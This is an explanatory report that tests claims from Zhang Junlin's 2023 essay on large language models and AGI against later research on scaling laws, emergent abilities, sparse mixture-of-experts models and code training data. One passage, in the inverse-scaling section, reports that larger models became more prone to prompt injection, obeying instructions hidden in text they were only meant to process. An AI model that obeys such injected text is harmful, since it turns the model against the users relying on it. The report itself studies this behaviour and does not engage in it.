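# Zhang Junlin's 2023 essay on large language models and AGI, and his later predictions, checked against events

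## Zhang Junlin and the argument of the 2023 essay

Zhang Junlin (张俊林) is a machine-learning researcher who has published from Sina Weibo, the Beijing company that runs the microblogging platform Weibo. In 2023 he published a Chinese-language essay on large language models and how they might lead to artificial general intelligence. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The San Francisco company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and researchers in China were asking why nobody there had built it first.

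The essay's page on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, carries a notice against its use, and nothing below draws on the essay's text. The questions examined here are based on a short third-party summary, but no independent account confirms that summary, the essay's exact date or its reception. This report therefore presents the claims as positions in the debate of the time and attributes them to people who demonstrably held them. It attributes them to Zhang only where his other work supports doing so. The only independent account of his views is Li Wei's (立委, 2025) *Does the New Reasoning Paradigm (Query+CoT+Answer) Support a New Scaling Law?*, which concerns a later article and discusses Zhang's reading of scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how a model's error falls as parameters, data or computation grow.

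His research record is easier to establish. He developed FiBiNET with Tongwen Huang and Zhiqi Zhang to predict click-through rates, or how likely a user is to click on an advertisement or recommended item. *FiBiNet++* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2022) redesigned the model and cut its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) by a factor of 12 to 16 on three public datasets, not counting the tables that turn each input feature into numbers. It also reported better predictions. Specialists still refer to the original model, for example in *Dual-Stream MLP is All You Need for CTR Prediction* (2026). A profile under the name "junlin zhang" appears on the page of WeiboAI, the group that released the small reasoning model described in *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025).

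Engineers design a click predictor for one task, train it on records of clicks and judge it by how well it predicts more of them. Most language research once worked the same way, and the argument about LLMs in 2022 and 2023 was largely about giving up this single-task approach.

### How a language model learns

The linguist Yuan Yulin set out the mechanism for readers without a technical background. As Yuan (2024), in *ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models*, explains, a language model treats a sentence as a chain of conditional probabilities:

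P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · … · P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text as probable as possible. In practice, it does this by increasing the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. Suppose the text runs "I like my coffee with cream and" and the next word is "sugar". A model that gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5 receives a penalty of about 0.7 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.5), while a model that gave it 0.01 receives about 4.6. The text already contains the answer, so nobody has to label it, and developers could therefore train on far more material than human annotators could have prepared.

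Yuan explains the adjustment with a borrowed analogy, in which a tangle of pipes and valves feeds some 50,000 taps, one for each word in the vocabulary. Water should come out of the right tap only. When it comes out of the wrong one, someone must trace the pipes backwards and tighten or loosen each valve a little, knowing that most valves serve many taps. In a network the valves are parameters, and an algorithm called backpropagation works out how far to turn each. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends, has 175 billion parameters, which start at random values.

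The largest GPT-3 model turns each token into a list of 12,288 numbers and passes it through 96 layers. Each layer has two parts. In the attention step, a token's "query" list describes what information is relevant to it, and every other token's "key" list describes what information that token holds. Where the two match, information passes from the other token to the first. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query for "his" might describe a male noun, which the key for "John" matches. A feed-forward step then processes each token separately, using patterns learned from the training data. Yuan calculates that each feed-forward layer has about 1.2 billion parameters and that all 96 have 116 billion, two thirds of the model's total.

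A user can steer a pre-trained model with a prompt, which is the text the model continues. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that a few worked examples in the prompt, such as English words followed by their French translations, were enough for the model to continue the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples change only the text that the model is continuing, not its parameters.

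A raw pre-trained model makes a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good answers that people have written. They usually also have people rank the model's own answers, train a second model to predict those rankings, and use reinforcement learning to make highly ranked kinds of answer more likely. ChatGPT was trained this way. Li Di, chief executive of the Chinese chatbot company Xiaoice, said in an interview that ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, not a new generation, and that its novelty lay in training methods that improved conversation. The interview appears in translation in ChinaTalk's *ChatGPT*, a collection of Chinese reactions from December 2022.

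### From one model per task to one model for all

Before pre-training became standard, teams built a separate system for each language task, such as translating or working out whom a pronoun refers to, and trained it on labelled examples of that task. Pre-training moved most of the learning into a shared first stage that wasn't aimed at any particular task. A team could then fine-tune the resulting model, adjusting its parameters on a modest set of examples for its own task. Researchers still specialised in individual tasks, but they all started from the same kind of model.

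Prompting also threatened that arrangement. Fu, Khot and Peng (2022) described a potential paradigm shift from fine-tuning small models to in-context learning with large ones. They based this on what they called emergent abilities, which appear to be absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They named complex reasoning, reasoning from knowledge, and robustness on data unlike the training data. They cautioned that large models were expensive and hard to use and might give only middling results, so researchers needed very clear reasons to switch.

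Fu and colleagues finished their English version on 20 November 2022, ten days before ChatGPT came out, and the Chinese version on 24 December. Chinese-speaking researchers could therefore already read about the shift before 2023, so anyone who described it that year was not predicting it, though the description could still be right and useful to readers.

Pronoun resolution is a practical example of the change. Yuan gave ChatGPT the sentence "Pete envies Martin because he is very successful", and it took "he" to be Martin. When Yuan changed "successful" to "unsuccessful", it chose Pete. It did equally well with Chinese sentences about a pupil who cannot see the blackboard because "he" is too tall or too short, and with versions in which the pupil can see. Linguists have long disputed whether syntax, meaning or context governs such cases. ChatGPT, a general model with no module for pronouns,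 handled them and gave reasons for its choices. Yuan gave only a handful of examples, modelled on published test sets, and no error rate, so they illustrate the ability but don't measure it.

### Why ChatGPT did not come from China

The question stung because China had reason to expect better. Che wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the country had competed with the United States in AI since the 2010s and led in areas such as facial recognition, and that a 2017 government plan aimed for world leadership by 2030. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the American export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT a month later as two shocks.

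Chips are a weak explanation for the lag that winter, because controls that began in October could not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from building a ChatGPT by November. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *Why China has yet to release a rival to ChatGPT* (Matsakis, 2023), thought the controls unlikely to put China at a significant disadvantage even over the next few years. Chinese groups had also already built large models. GovAI's *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* examined 26 large pre-trained models from China. One of the best known, Wu Dao, reached 1.75 trillion parameters in June 2021 according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, ten times as many as GPT-3. A parameter count is a poor guide to quality, since it leaves out how much text a model has learned from and how much computation goes into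 each token, but it does show that someone in China was willing to pay for a very large model.

Other explanations were institutional. Matsakis listed censorship rules that make an unpredictable chatbot dangerous to release, new regulation of synthetic media, and the loss of talent, since China produced around 30% of leading AI researchers but most of them went on to live and work in the United States. Sheehan added that Chinese technology firms were more constrained by the profit motive and had a shorter tradition of open-ended research. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University said no Chinese company was investing heavily in fundamental research, according to Jiang's *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*.

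Another explanation is that Chinese groups had the means but a different idea of what language models were for. Bao Yungang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences came close to this view when he ranked visionary leaders above teams and funding in his list of causes. Huang Minlie, a Tsinghua professor who had founded a chatbot company, made a better argument for it in his ChinaTalk interview. He said that OpenAI's instruction-following models were unimpressive on academic benchmarks, and perhaps even a step back, but that the data from real users astonished him. A laboratory that saw a language model as a component for scoring well on established tasks would have stopped after seeing those benchmark results, while one that wanted a general assistant would have carried on.

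Google's experience fits this reading. It had money, chips and a strong research tradition, yet its hurried preview of the chatbot Bard met a cool response. But it is easy to credit the winner with "vision" afterwards, and Bao himself remarked that one could ask Stanford or MIT the same question. Purpose and resources are also hard to separate, because a laboratory with a grand aim raises money for it. OpenAI, for example, became a capped-profit company in 2019 to fund its aim, and Bao considered this change a major contributor to its success.

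People disagreed about the size of the lag as much as about its cause. Matsakis wrote that Chinese models usually trailed American ones by one to two years, while a Microsoft executive she cited spoke of months. Her example of a Chinese success, Tsinghua's GLM-130B, outperformed GPT-3 two years after GPT-3 appeared. The estimates may not conflict, since one can date the gap by published research, by the best available model or by a product released to the public.

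### The case for language models as a route to AGI

The strongest case for optimism starts from the training task. Predicting the next word well takes more than grammar. To finish a sentence about a blocked view, a model needs something that works like knowledge of height and position. Yuan argues that regularities in language often follow regularities in the physical world, so a model that learns the first tends to pick up the second. Text is also plentiful and needs no labelling. Shu, Li and colleagues add in *Large Language Models* that a model's perplexity (roughly, how many words it is choosing between) falls predictably as parameters and data increase. If some abilities also appear only above a certain size, small experiments understate what a large model will do, and a laboratory that waits for proof at small scale will wait too long. Prompting and instruction training let ordinary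 people use these abilities through plain language. On this view, generality is the main purpose of LLMs, and a company that uses them only to improve its existing products has misunderstood them.

Each step is open to challenge. Perplexity is averaged over all text, so it can fall without a matching gain in the rarer kinds of text that carry careful reasoning. Wang Yonggang of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures warned in the ChinaTalk collection that the theory behind such systems could not guarantee logically correct output. Li Di gave an example in which ChatGPT was asked whom the hero of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the classic Chinese novel, should marry, and suggested his grandmother.

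Such doubts persisted among senior Chinese scientists. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents many who thought it ill-advised to rely on large models alone to reach AGI. The full report, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists unreliable output and deficits in reasoning among the known weaknesses, and warns that Western companies may have few alternatives if this approach fails. The two camps disagree about whether such failures shrink as models and training grow, or whether they require a different kind of system. Later models can provide evidence on that.

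### What can be checked, and how

Five claims from this debate are definite enough to test. They differ in kind, and a fair test has to respect that.

| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models and more training data will keep bringing gains | Forecast | Gains stop, or come only from other changes |
| Some abilities appear only above a certain scale | Description | The jump vanishes under a different measure, or small models show the ability |
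| Training on computer code is a source of reasoning ability | Description, of a cause | Models with and without code in their training reason equally well |
| Researchers should pursue particular directions | Recommendation | Few took them up, or those who did gained little |
| China trails the United States by a stated margin, for a stated reason | Description; a forecast where it says how the gap will change | Dated comparisons of models show another margin, or the gap moves while the supposed cause stays put |

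The claim about code is part of a wider effort to explain where the new abilities came from. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a December 2022 essay in which Yao Fu tried to trace those abilities to their sources.

A forecast counts as borne out if the predicted event happened in the form and time given. It is partly borne out if the direction was right but the size, date or cause was wrong, and it is wrong if events went the other way. It is too vague to score if two informed readers could reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence, which is often the case when a forecast has no date. The same four verdicts apply to descriptions. A description that was reasonable on the evidence of early 2023 but was refuted by later work is still wrong, though it reflects less badly on whoever gave it. For recommendations, whether people followed the advice and whether it worked are separate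 questions, since a whole field can pursue an unproductive direction.

A verdict on any of these claims counts towards Zhang's own record only if his other writing, or an independent account of it, shows that he made the claim.

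## Whether scale keeps paying and abilities emerge

The optimistic case for language models rested on researchers' finding, before 2023, that prediction error falls steadily as developers add parameters, training text and computation. By then they also had a rule for allocating a computing budget, which was to increase parameters and text together. No independent account shows Zhang making either claim in 2023, so the verdicts below do not count towards his record.

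### The scaling formula and the smaller model that won

Researchers track prediction error as loss, the average over many tokens of the penalty described earlier. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can be certain that "sugar" comes after "cream and". A/Nᵅ is the loss added by using a network of finite size, and B/Dᵝ is the loss added by training it for a finite time on a sample of text. A, B, α and β are constants found by the fit. Each doubling of N shrinks A/Nᵅ by the same fraction, so in this formula the gains never stop, but each gain is smaller than the last and takes twice as many parameters.

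The computation needed for training, C, depends on the same two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and computing the correction through backpropagation takes about four more. This approximation makes it possible to compare two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
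| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Operations, by 6ND | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (average of 62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

By this approximation, Chinchilla used 17% more training compute than Gopher, though Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two amounts as equal. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and performed better with similar training compute. It also needed less compute to run, since each token passes through fewer parameters.

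With a fixed compute budget, a model with more parameters must be trained on fewer tokens. At the best split, a 1% rise in N lowers the size term by as much as the matching 1% cut in D raises the data term. If α and β are both 0.3, for illustration, the two terms are equal at that split. If each term is 1 there, quadrupling the parameters and quartering the tokens lowers the size term to 0.66 but raises the data term to 1.52, so the total rises from 2 to 2.18. Gopher was in roughly this position relative to Chinchilla, with too little training text for its number of parameters.

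Like most large models of its time, Gopher was trained on about 300 billion tokens, in line with a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's group recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, or roughly 3.2 times each.

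They traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each step and normally falls during a run. Kaplan's group used one schedule for every model and judged shorter runs by the losses partway through longer ones, before the rate had fallen. This made short runs look worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of the group's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

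The Chinchilla result rests on only two runs at full scale. Chinchilla was also trained on over four times as much text, which raises the chance that the text included some test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they thought leakage was less of a concern. Chinchilla did better on 51 MMLU subjects and worse on four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Three of these require careful step-by-step reasoning, which fits the worry that average error can fall without a matching gain in reasoning, but four subjects are too few to establish this. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted on average that the best model's overall MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that mark in March 2022.

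### What later work changed

Chinchilla's ratio became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest training loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on many more tokens per parameter, because each answer then costs less.

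The formula has a weakness of its own. It assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, tested that assumption by training about 1,000 models at a cost of roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. They found that the benefit of data depends on the size of the model, and proposed a replacement called Farseer. In simplified form it is

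L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N) · D^(−A(N))

U, B and A are now functions of N, so the formula allows models of different sizes to learn from data at different rates. The team fitted both formulas to small models and predicted the error of larger ones, measured in bits per character. Farseer's predictions were off by an average of 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for Chinchilla's formula. The largest test model had 25.1 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any model used in that fit.

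In Farseer, Li and colleagues also estimate that 20 tokens per parameter is right for budgets of around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations, and that the best ratio rises steadily after that. Chinchilla used the same budget as Gopher, which was hundreds of times larger, so by this estimate it should have been smaller and trained on more text. The bend in Hoffmann and colleagues' data had already suggested that they might still be overestimating the best model size. Li's team points out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 follow the rising ratio. This is weak support, because developers who wanted to save on running costs would also have trained smaller models on more text.

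This evidence bears out the claim that scale steadily lowers prediction error. Two groups with different data and formulas found the same smooth decline, and a formula fitted to small models predicted the error of larger ones to within 1%. The evidence also bears out the advice to enlarge data along with parameters, but the stronger version, that both should grow in equal proportion, is only partly right because data should grow faster at large compute budgets. Whether pre-training is now nearing its limits matters for Zhang's later forecasts.

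One can be confident in the scaling trend without being confident in any particular curve fitted to it. In June 2026 Lilian Weng, a former vice-president for safety research at OpenAI, published a long essay on scaling laws. A Chinese report on the essay, DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), describes scaling laws in its headline as the formula the AI industry trusts most, but less reliable than that trust implies.

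### Steady gains and sudden ones

People care more about particular tasks than about average loss. BestHub's *Emergence in Large Language Models* summarises a talk from a 2023 Chinese symposium on ChatGPT that described three patterns in how task performance changes as models grow. On tasks that depend on knowledge, models improve steadily. On tasks with many steps, they mostly fail at first and then improve sharply, often above 100 billion parameters. On some other tasks, they get worse before they recover. The summary doesn't name the speaker, so it shows that these ideas were circulating in China but not that Zhang held them.

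The main source for the claim that abilities improve suddenly with scale is *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* by Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). They call an ability emergent if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' results. Their paper is mainly a survey of published results for model families including GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. They plotted each score against training computation and looked for curves that stayed near random guessing and then rose well above it. The amount of computation at which scores rose varied widely, as the cases below show.

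| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from written reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people hold false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
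| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training task was the cause. PaLM later passed with a similar design and far more computation.

In these results, the size at which an ability appears differs between models. Basic arithmetic emerged at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 and at 68 billion in LaMDA. With ten worked examples, Chinchilla scored 66.7% on TruthfulQA, while Gopher, which was four times larger, scored 43.7%. Wei and colleagues said that better data could lower a threshold and that no single measure captures scale. A raw parameter count is even less informative for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

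The survey also conflicts with how the symposium talk sorted tasks. By that sorting, scores on MMLU, which is largely a test of knowledge, should have improved steadily with scale. Wei's group found that models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better.

### The argument over metrics

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. A model's chance of answering correctly may rise smoothly with scale, but an all-or-nothing score hides the early progress. When they plotted the same results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth.

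For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long, only an exact match counts as correct, and the model has the same independent chance p of getting each token right. Its chance of answering correctly is then p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model's score barely moves, but an equal improvement from 0.7 to 0.9 raises it sharply. The logarithm of the whole answer's probability, 10 · log p, rises gradually throughout.

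Wei's group had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss improved even among small models whose scores were close to random. But they thought the metric did not fully explain the jumps, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right. This objection is weaker than it looks, because multiple-choice scores also have a threshold. A model gets no credit until the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one, so a smooth rise in probability can make the score jump.

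Their other reply is harder to dismiss. Even though they knew that loss improves smoothly, they couldn't predict the scale at which a task would become solvable. To a user, a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Schaeffer's group can be right that nothing sudden happens inside the model, and the model can still become useful suddenly and without much warning.

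Schaeffer's group allowed that some jumps might be genuine and called for studies of what happens inside models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* later took up that suggestion with continuous, internal measures and still found abrupt changes. This counts against the view that every jump is an artefact of scoring and, because the models were small, against the view that only very large models change abruptly.

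In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty on tasks where performance had seemed to jump, and found that the mix of easy and hard questions was a cause. As models grew, performance on hard questions fell and then rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose steadily. The overall score stayed flat in the early stages because the two trends cancelled each other out, then rose sharply once performance on easy questions began to rise again. Researchers who plot easy and hard questions separately may therefore be able to predict a jump.

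The claim that some abilities appear only above a certain scale is partly right. Scores on many tasks did jump, and nobody could reliably predict when. But the claim is wrong if it means that small models made no progress, or that each ability always appears at the same model size. The figure of 100 billion parameters is the least accurate part, since several of the abilities Wei's group listed appeared in much smaller models.

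### When larger models do worse first

The dip followed by recovery became a research topic through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a $250,000 contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew more than eighty entries, and the organisers gave awards to eleven. In one, Redefine, the prompt tells the model to treat "998+109" as text and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and answers 1.

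The contest had used models of up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as the contest's models. As model size increased, performance fell and then recovered on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

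Their suggested explanation, which they called speculative and did not test directly, is that each task contains a distracting wrong task. A small model can do neither and guesses. A medium-sized model has learned to do the wrong one, such as adding the numbers, and so scores below chance. A large model can ignore the wrong task. Their results with prompts fit this explanation. Scores on four tasks, including Redefine, had kept falling as models grew, but a single worked example in the prompt stopped the decline on Redefine and produced a recovery on the other three.

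Written reasoning also helped. According to the symposium talk, it turns a dip into steady improvement. This happened on four of the nine classification tasks that still dipped after one worked example. For one of the four, Redefine, Wei and colleagues attributed the change to small models doing worse with written reasoning than without it.

"Recovery" can also overstate the improvement. The largest version of PaLM often scored close to or below the smallest, and on a test of negation even the best model was near chance. The study used only four sizes of PaLM, so an apparent upturn could depend on a single model.

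The contest's own paper, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), reports the opposite pattern on a task that tests prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction contained in text it is only supposed to process. As models grew, they at first resisted better and then became more susceptible, and the paper predicts that this kind of susceptibility will keep growing with scale. The dip and recovery does occur on some tasks, but it is not a general rule. Performance that falls as models grow may not recover at the next size up, and performance that has been improving may start to fall.

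## Whether research took the directions he recommended

Extra scale did not improve every task, so researchers also had to choose what else to work on. Much of the advice in 2023 fell under six headings: stronger reasoning, fields beyond language such as vision and robotics, easier human interfaces, harder evaluations, better data, and sparse models. No independent account shows Zhang recommending all six. His views that spring are better documented in an answer he wrote on Zhihu about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The data-science publisher DataFunTalk condensed the answer as *Key Technical Directions Highlighted in the GPT‑4 Report*. In it, Zhang took some trends from OpenAI's report: secrecy about leading models, the use of small models to predict what large ones will do, and open tools for evaluation. He added low-cost imitation of ChatGPT and embodied AI, meaning models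 that perceive and act through a physical body.

| Direction | Did researchers take it up? | Did it pay off? | Independent record of Zhang recommending it in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger reasoning | Yes | Yes, from late 2024 | No |
| Vision and other media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robotics | Yes | Less clear | Yes |
| Easier interfaces | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harder evaluations | Yes | Partly | Yes |
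| Better data | Yes | Yes, though quality is hard to separate from quantity | Only for cheap instruction data |
| Sparse models | Yes | Yes | No |

### Reasoning, robots and tests

Others also called for better reasoning. Fu and colleagues had singled out complex reasoning in 2022, and 刘, 户 and colleagues (2023), in *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向* ("Key technologies and future directions of large models"), made reasoning and evaluation one of their five areas of research. The big gains came later. At a Beijing Normal University seminar in December 2024, recorded in *大语言模型时代新闻传播学科新问题再思考* (2024), Xu Xiaoke said that OpenAI's o1 model had greatly raised accuracy on logical problems such as mathematics and coding.

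Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models until March 2026, credits such gains to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, according to TMTPost's *离职阿里后,林俊旸首次复盘千问得失*. This training rewards a model for answers that are correct, not merely plausible. Advice in 2023 to work on reasoning gave researchers the right goal but not this method, which was the hard part.

Zhang did commit himself on vision and robotics, citing PaLM-E, a Google model that combined language with images and robot control, as an example of the next research focus. Vision was a safe choice because Chinese laboratories were already working on it. GovAI lists Zidong Taichu, a model for images, text and sound that the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2021. Xu counted better handling of images and video among the clear advances of 2024.

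Robotics moved more slowly. zhangxinyue (2025), reporting for TMTPost in December, still described "world models", which are meant to help robots act in their surroundings, as a growing focus for the industry. Researchers did pursue the direction Zhang recommended, but general-purpose robots were still a goal. He also predicted that the next five to ten years, up to 2033, would be a golden decade for developing AGI, but he did not say what would make it golden, so the prediction is too vague to score.

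Interfaces improved when instruction training let people use plain language instead of carefully built prompts. By the end of 2024, Xu saw a further shift from typing on phones and tablets to speaking, with manufacturers selling "AI phones" and "AI PCs". He also noted progress in agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

Zhang's advice on evaluation was more specific. He thought Chinese models especially needed an open framework for finding their weaknesses, and called the area largely empty. That was an overstatement, because two Chinese benchmarks, CLUE and CUGE, were already in wide use, though they grew out of the older practice of scoring models on set language tasks. The gap was in judging open-ended conversation, and Chinese researchers began to fill it that same year with tests that combined multiple-choice questions, free answers graded by GPT-4 and side-by-side comparisons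 by people. New tests are still needed, since each one becomes less useful as models approach full marks or learn its questions.

Research also partly supported Zhang's interest in predicting how large models will perform from small ones. Farseer's error forecasts show that this works for average loss, but researchers still could not reliably predict when a given ability would appear. The idea came from OpenAI, and Zhang was relaying it.

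Developers plainly took the advice to use more data, as the ratio of training tokens to parameters shows. Huawei's PanGu team stopped training its model of about 200 billion parameters after 40 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter, a hundredth of Chinchilla's ratio. DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes as high-quality. That is 22 tokens per parameter, or 400 if only the parameters the model uses on a given token are counted. It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from better data, because DeepSeek also increased the amount.

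### How a sparse model routes tokens

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token because of a change to the feed-forward step. In a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A sparse design called a mixture of experts has many smaller networks, the experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

Suppose a token reaches one of DeepSeek-V3's sparse layers as a list of numbers, u. The layer then works as follows:

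1. The router compares u with a learned list eᵢ for each of 256 experts. It gives each expert a score sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ), where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Those eight process u, and the layer adds up their outputs, giving each a weight in proportion to its score. If there were only two, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
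4. The layer adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token.

The next layer has its own experts and selects among them separately. The router and the experts are trained together, without anyone assigning an expert to a subject such as mathematics or French, and the resulting division of labour need not match any human subject.

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 5.5%, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Using eight of 256 experts would bring the share to only 3%, but the attention steps and the shared expert also run for every token. This design reduces arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all 671 billion parameters must stay available.

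The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model with two dense ones. At about two operations per active parameter, the cost of processing a token is roughly:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 72 billion | 405 billion |
| Operations per token | 74 billion | 144 billion | 810 billion |

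Before any training to follow instructions, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on most of the benchmarks in the report with an eleventh of the arithmetic per token. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because the models also learned from different data. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. A dense model of the same total size would have needed 18 times as many operations for the same text. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that the training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips and cost about $5.5 million.

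DeepSeek's own contribution was to divide the experts into smaller ones. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, splitting each expert into m pieces and using m times as many of them takes about the same amount of computation but gives the router more combinations to choose from. With 16 experts and two in use, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four, the router chooses eight from 64, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations.

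Routers also tend to overuse a few experts and leave the rest poorly trained. Designers had usually added a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but this can interfere with learning to predict text. DeepSeek-V3 mainly makes small adjustments to the scores the router uses to select experts, lowering them for overused experts and raising them for underused ones.

None of this was new in 2023. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the use of experts in translation models to Google's GShard in 2020, and Chinese groups followed quickly. Alibaba's M6-10T reached 10 trillion parameters in October 2021. By GovAI's figures, it had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained with less than 2% of the computation. M6-10T was not widely copied, so sparsity alone was not enough. DeepSeek combined sparsity with far more text and computation.

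Developers have since gone further in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the fine-grained and shared experts and replaces the dense feed-forward networks that remained in V3's first few layers with experts chosen by a fixed rule from the token's identity alone. Anyone who recommended sparse models in early 2023 was right, but could draw on several years of published work.

### Does training on code teach reasoning?

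A more surprising version of the advice about data was that training on computer code improves a model's reasoning even on tasks unrelated to programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to Yao Fu's essay of December 2022. No independent account shows Zhang making the claim. The claim is plausible because a program sets out a procedure in exact steps, each depending on those before it, which ordinary prose seldom does. But the evidence at the time was mostly that some strong models had trained on a lot of code, and those models also differed in many other ways.

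*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports a more direct test. It compares a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on text and code with text-only models of 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, all tested without worked examples in the prompt. The model trained on code did better than both text-only models on most of the reasoning tasks, few of which involved code. On those tasks, adding code helped more than multiplying the parameters by five. Parameter count is a weak basis for comparison, though, because a large model trained on too little text is easy to beat, as Gopher was.

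If a model reasons better after code is added to its training data, the cause might be the code or simply the extra data. For example, a model trained on 100 billion tokens of text plus 20 billion tokens of code has more data than one trained on the text alone. Replacing 20 billion tokens of text with code keeps the total the same, but then the model loses some text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) tests both arrangements across a range of proportions. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a strict structure, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. The paper also cites an observational study that found no benefit from code on a set of tasks drawn from cognitive psychology.

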